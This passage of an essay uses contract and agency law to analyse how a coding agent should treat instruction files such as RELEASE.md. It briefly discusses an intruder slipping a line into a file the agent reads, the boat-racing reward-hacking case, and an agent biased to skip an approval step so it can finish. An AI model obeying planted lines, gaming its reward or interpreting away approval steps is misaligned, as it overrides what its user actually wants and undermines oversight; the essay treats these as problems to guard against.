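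Most contract cases have no counterpart to the stranger who slips a line into RELEASE.md, who is anonymous and will probably never have to defend it. A contract's drafter is usually identifiable and answerable. The AIA sells its conditions under its own name, and G & G Builders, which wanted to rely on them, had to defend them in court.

The words "persons designated by the principal" suggest a reply. By pointing to the team's page, the developer designates the colleagues who maintain it. An intruder isn't one of them, so the intruder's line never gets the developer's authority, even though it is in a file that the developer adopted. What remains is a problem of evidence, and a hard one. The agent sees only text, and the repository's record of who made each change is little help if the intruder has stolen a colleague's password. (Under Anthropic's scheme a file never gains authority at all,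 but an intruder's line is equally poor evidence of what the user wants.)

### Do the courts' conditions detect adoption?

The courts' conditions have the advantage of coming from real disputes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. It argues that law is detailed because courts have had to test it against actual disagreements, whereas AI developers' specifications have traditionally offered few concrete applications. Courts developed the rules on incorporation by reference in this way, after people lost money because a contract mentioned a document without adopting it or adopted one that nobody could find.

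But the conditions can also be met when nobody has adopted the terms in any ordinary sense. Courts enforce software licences that almost nobody opens, and one court incorporated the charter broker's terms although the broker had called them information only. An agent that applied the law unchanged would have to treat every ordinary line of any page the developer could have opened as the developer's choice, which would give documents too much power.

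Most of this trouble comes from the duty to read, which exists largely to protect the other party. American law is much more demanding when the person seeking consent is one's own agent. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, an agent who wants permission to do something otherwise disloyal, such as acting for the buyer while selling the principal's house, must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The agent may skip disclosure only if the principal has shown that they already know the facts or don't want to know them. The agent isn't excused just because the principal could have found out the facts.

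That section covers conflicts of interest, which a step in RELEASE.md doesn't usually create. Still, the section undermines the idea that a chance to read is as good as reading. An agent should keep the conditions about clear reference and identity, and treat the developer's chance to read the page as weak evidence of agreement.

### No opponent and no judge

Contract law's conditions also developed in disputes between opposing parties, such as G & G Builders and Randie Lawson. A coding agent gains nothing if RELEASE.md binds the developer, so equally strict conditions for instruction files could get in the way.

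*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) examined this difference before language-model agents existed. It compares the goals that designers give an AI system to an *incomplete contract*, one that doesn't provide for everything that might happen. Human agents have their own interests and need incentives to put the principal's first, whereas an AI system has, in principle, only the goal its designer gave it. But the goal as written often differs from the one the designer intended. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the AI and the human are still in a strategic contest wherever the written and intended goals differ.

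A coding agent could have a bias of this kind. If its training rewarded finished tasks, it might favor whichever reading of RELEASE.md lets it finish, and decide that a step requiring a colleague's approval doesn't apply today. A fixed rule, such as "a step in a file the user named counts unless the user excluded it", makes it harder for a biased agent to skip such a step. Some of contract law's strictness is therefore useful even when nobody is in the builder's position, because it protects the developer from the agent's bias and from intruders.

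The difference in timing is harder to answer. Courts decide after the dispute has arisen, when they can order the loser to pay, and in an ordinary civil case a side needs only to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. An agent has to decide before it acts, though it can ask first.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the developer wants the old backups deleted, and a mistake would lose the team 100 hours of work. Going ahead has an expected loss of ten hours, while asking might take five minutes, so the agent should ask, even though a court that was 90% sure would enforce the term. But if the doubtful step took only two minutes to undo, the expected loss from going ahead would be 12 seconds, and asking would waste more time.

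The certainty an agent needs should therefore depend on the possible harm far more than it does in court. Courts do require clearer notice of harsh terms, but they still have to decide whether the term binds.

No one reviews the agent's interpretation before it acts, unless the agent stops to ask. Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* that the norms in Anthropic's document are enforceable only through code and training, without an outside court. There is also no outside court to review an agent's interpretation of RELEASE.md.

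The argument from contracting parties to users and agents therefore fails as stated. Good evidence of adoption in a contract is usually good evidence in a conversation with an agent too, but an agent shouldn't copy the courts' rule for when that evidence is enough.

### Agency law as a rival

Agency law deals with relationships in which one person acts for another and under that person's control, which is much closer to the relationship between a user and an AI agent. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has communicated by words or conduct, so a hunch about what the principal would like isn't enough.

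Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, the agent's authority covers whatever the principal has stated or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, considering the context, any circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty. In the casebook's example, an agent driving a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system.

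The casebook also has an exercise much like the case of instruction files. A photographer, Pat, employs Anne as a business manager and authorizes her to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what Pat has told her, Anne believes her authority goes no further. A magazine sends a cheque with "Endorsement constitutes a release of all claims" printed on the back, and Anne endorses it. The casebook leaves readers to work out whether she had authority to give up Pat's claims against the magazine.

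Under section 2.02 she probably didn't. She understood the limit on her authority, and the magazine couldn't enlarge it by printing something on a cheque. An agent that opens a file is in a similar position when a stranger's line purports to give a routine act some further effect. (Whether the magazine could still hold Pat to the release is a separate matter, which depends on what Pat had led the magazine to believe.)

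In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies these rules to a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user hasn't said which platform to use, what the agent may buy and sell, or how it may market the goods, so the agent has to exercise discretion. Kolt concludes that authority develops through continuing interpretation and interaction, and is not a "rigid or static mandate." A human agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification, although asking too often defeats the purpose of delegating.

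Kolt suggests two ways to guide an AI agent's discretion. The first is a duty of loyalty to the principal. Kolt quotes DeMott's *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014) for the rule that an agent may not exploit gaps or "arguable ambiguities" in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party, unless the principal consents. A coding agent would break this rule if it interpreted away an approval step in RELEASE.md so that it could finish sooner. The second is to train "humble" agents that are uncertain about their principal's goals, since they are more likely to ask.

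Agency law is also an imperfect fit, since much of it concerns whether a principal is bound to outsiders, which rarely comes up when an agent runs tests. Section 2.02 depends on what the agent knows, and Kolt points out that there is no settled way to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". This is less of a problem for instruction files, because a session log can show exactly which lines the model received. That is better evidence of notice than courts usually have about people, though the log can't show whether line 400 of a long file affected what the model did.

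*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. That limited use is enough here, because the question is how an AI agent should read an instruction file, not whether a court would consider the AI a legal agent.

### One release under both models

The two bodies of law often agree about RELEASE.md, so a useful comparison needs a case where they might disagree. Suppose that on Tuesday a developer types, "Release version 4.2. Follow docs/RELEASE.md." The file includes a step to announce the release on the company's public account. While checking the team's task list, the agent finds a note from the developer that version 4.2 must not be announced until Thursday.

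The download site also rejects packages without the company's digital signature. RELEASE.md doesn't mention signing. The instructions are in docs/SIGNING.md, which the developer doesn't mention either. Finally, RELEASE.md requires a second run of the full tests, which takes three hours and looks pointless to the agent.

| Awkward fact | Incorporation by reference | Agency law |
|---|---|---|
| The page calls for an announcement, but the developer's note calls for silence | Announce the release | Hold the announcement and tell the developer |
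| Nobody has referred to SIGNING.md, but the site requires a signature | Disregard SIGNING.md | Sign the package as SIGNING.md directs |
| The second test run looks pointless | Run the tests again | Run them again, but with more room for excuses |

Agency law handles the announcement better than contract law does. The step passes the contract test because the developer named the page clearly and it is an ordinary step. The note appears in neither the request nor the page. Under agency law it still matters, because the agent has notice of it and no reasonable person who had read it would post the announcement on Tuesday.

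It does better on the signature too. The developer wants customers to have version 4.2, and they can't get it from the site without a signature, so signing the package is necessary to the objective. SIGNING.md describes how the team does something the developer has already authorized. This is close to OpenAI's rule on implicit authority. If the agent would first have to obtain the signing key from somebody else, it should ask.

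The tests show the weakness of agency law as a model. Section 8.09 requires the agent to comply with the instruction, so the correct answer is the same under both models. But an agent that constantly asks what the developer would reasonably want can easily conclude that nobody would want to wait three hours for nothing. Kolt quotes the Restatement's warning that agents may depart from instructions because they read them from a different perspective than the principal does. The second run might be meant to catch an intermittent fault, and the agent has no way of knowing that.

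The table slightly understates what contract law as a whole can do. Courts can read unclear words in light of the circumstances, and they sometimes imply a term that a contract needs in order to work. A judge might reach the signature in one of these ways, but not through incorporation by reference, which determines only which written terms become part of the contract.

The models also treat time differently. Contract law generally fixes what the parties agreed when they agreed it, so courts had to develop separate limits on clauses that let one side change the terms. Under section 2.01, authority depends on what the agent believes when the agent acts. Under section 3.09, it also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". If someone has rewritten RELEASE.md since the developer approved it, the agent needs to consider whether the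 developer would still agree, which doesn't require a special rule about amendments.

Agency law is therefore the better foundation, but it gives an agent little help with interpreting documents. A "reasonable person in the agent's position" still has to decide whether "see RELEASE.md" adopts the file, which of two release guides the developer meant, and whether citing a file for version numbers also adopts its instruction to email customers. Courts have answered questions like these in contract cases. The agent can use those answers as evidence of what the developer wanted, then consider the context and the possible harm before it acts.

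A weaker version of the argument works. What counts as evidence of adoption between contracting parties usually also counts as evidence between a user and an agent. Contract law can therefore help an agent work out which text the developer probably meant to adopt, but it doesn't follow that the agent should carry out every line of that text.

### What the documents leave out

Even a file that the developer has plainly adopted will not cover everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it is put to work, there is a vase in its path. The robot's reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract didn't mention the vase either would walk around it. The worker knows that the contract has implied terms, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

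The vase problem can also arise with RELEASE.md. The file might contain the step "Copy the package to the shared folder" when that folder already holds a colleague's file with the same name. Neither the request nor RELEASE.md has a term protecting the colleague's file, and incorporation by reference can't add one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the system's own goal, as the human worker does. They don't think designers could write all those norms down, because the right action depends on the setting. For example, the vase may not matter if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

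Language models now seem to do much of this. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts, typically one about what should happen if some event occurred. They then asked people and language models to predict the term from the rest of the contract and a situation in which it would apply. Ordinary people were right about half the time, which was twice the rate expected from chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

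This is encouraging for a rule that relies on an agent's reasonable understanding. But the models were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen an idiosyncratic hidden term, whereas they were almost always right when the term was commercially normal. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and only a third from the particular contract's wording.

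An agent that guesses what a team wants will probably guess best when the team is typical. Teams often write instruction files because their practices are unusual, and the second test run may be an example. The agent therefore has good reason to give a written step more weight than its own sense of what is normal. However, the experiment concerned contracts, and each answer was only a prediction, so a wrong answer could not delete anything, as a wrong action by an agent can.

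Kolt, Caputo and colleagues divide a broader program of borrowing from law into three parts: making AI systems comply with legal rules, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, and using legal concepts as a blueprint for their design. Under the third, they discuss agency law, the duty of loyalty, and shareholders' rights to information and control. Incorporation by reference would also fit there, supplemented by methods of interpretation, but apparently nobody has yet proposed it for instruction files.

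One of their main reasons for turning to law doesn't transfer well to instruction files. They hold that law's advantages come mainly from its public legitimacy, since legislatures and courts make it through accountable procedures. That is a good reason for an AI system to obey the law against fraud, but it gives almost no support to a rule about whether "see RELEASE.md" adopts a file, because no legislature or court has decided anything about RELEASE.md. The borrowed rule has to be justified by its results.

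The argument also draws on a rather narrow range of legal traditions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of work on AI agents, observes that proposals in this area rely heavily on the common-law approach to principals and agents and leave out civil law, international law, religious law and customary law. Most of the case law on incorporation by reference considered here likewise comes from American and English courts. Germany's highest civil court took a noticeably stricter view of silence than Arizona's did. An agent with users in both places would need a reason beyond the courts' authority to prefer one rule, since the courts disagree.

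### Whether models can apply graded rules

A rule that depends on wording, source, surprise and harm is useful only if models can apply it. OpenAI's public test of how closely its models follow its Model Spec offers some indirect evidence on this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance, that together cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, also an OpenAI model, graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

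GPT-4o, the oldest model that Guo and Wolfe tested, passed 72% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking did best, with 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe report improvement in respecting the chain of command, among other areas. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight the conversations by importance or by how common such situations are. The scores also predate the October 2026 edition of the Spec.

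None of these figures measures delegated authority separately. The 596 conversations cover 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause on average, so even a separate score for delegation would be weak evidence. The conversations involve simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and they exclude agentic settings, which OpenAI tests internally.

In one published example, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The correct response is one haiku. This tests whether the model knows whose instruction ranks higher. A model needs to know that to handle a file like RELEASE.md, but deciding whether to follow a step, ignore it, ask about it, or guess and report the guess is much harder.

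A more direct test would repeat the same request and change one fact about the file at a time. The step "Delete old builds" could come from the team's own page or from a file in a downloads folder. It could remove copies that the agent can rebuild in a minute or the only copies. The developer could have written "follow" or "see". A model that applied the graded rule would shift from following the step to asking about it as the source became less trustworthy and the potential harm grew, but would still follow it without asking if only the spelling changed.
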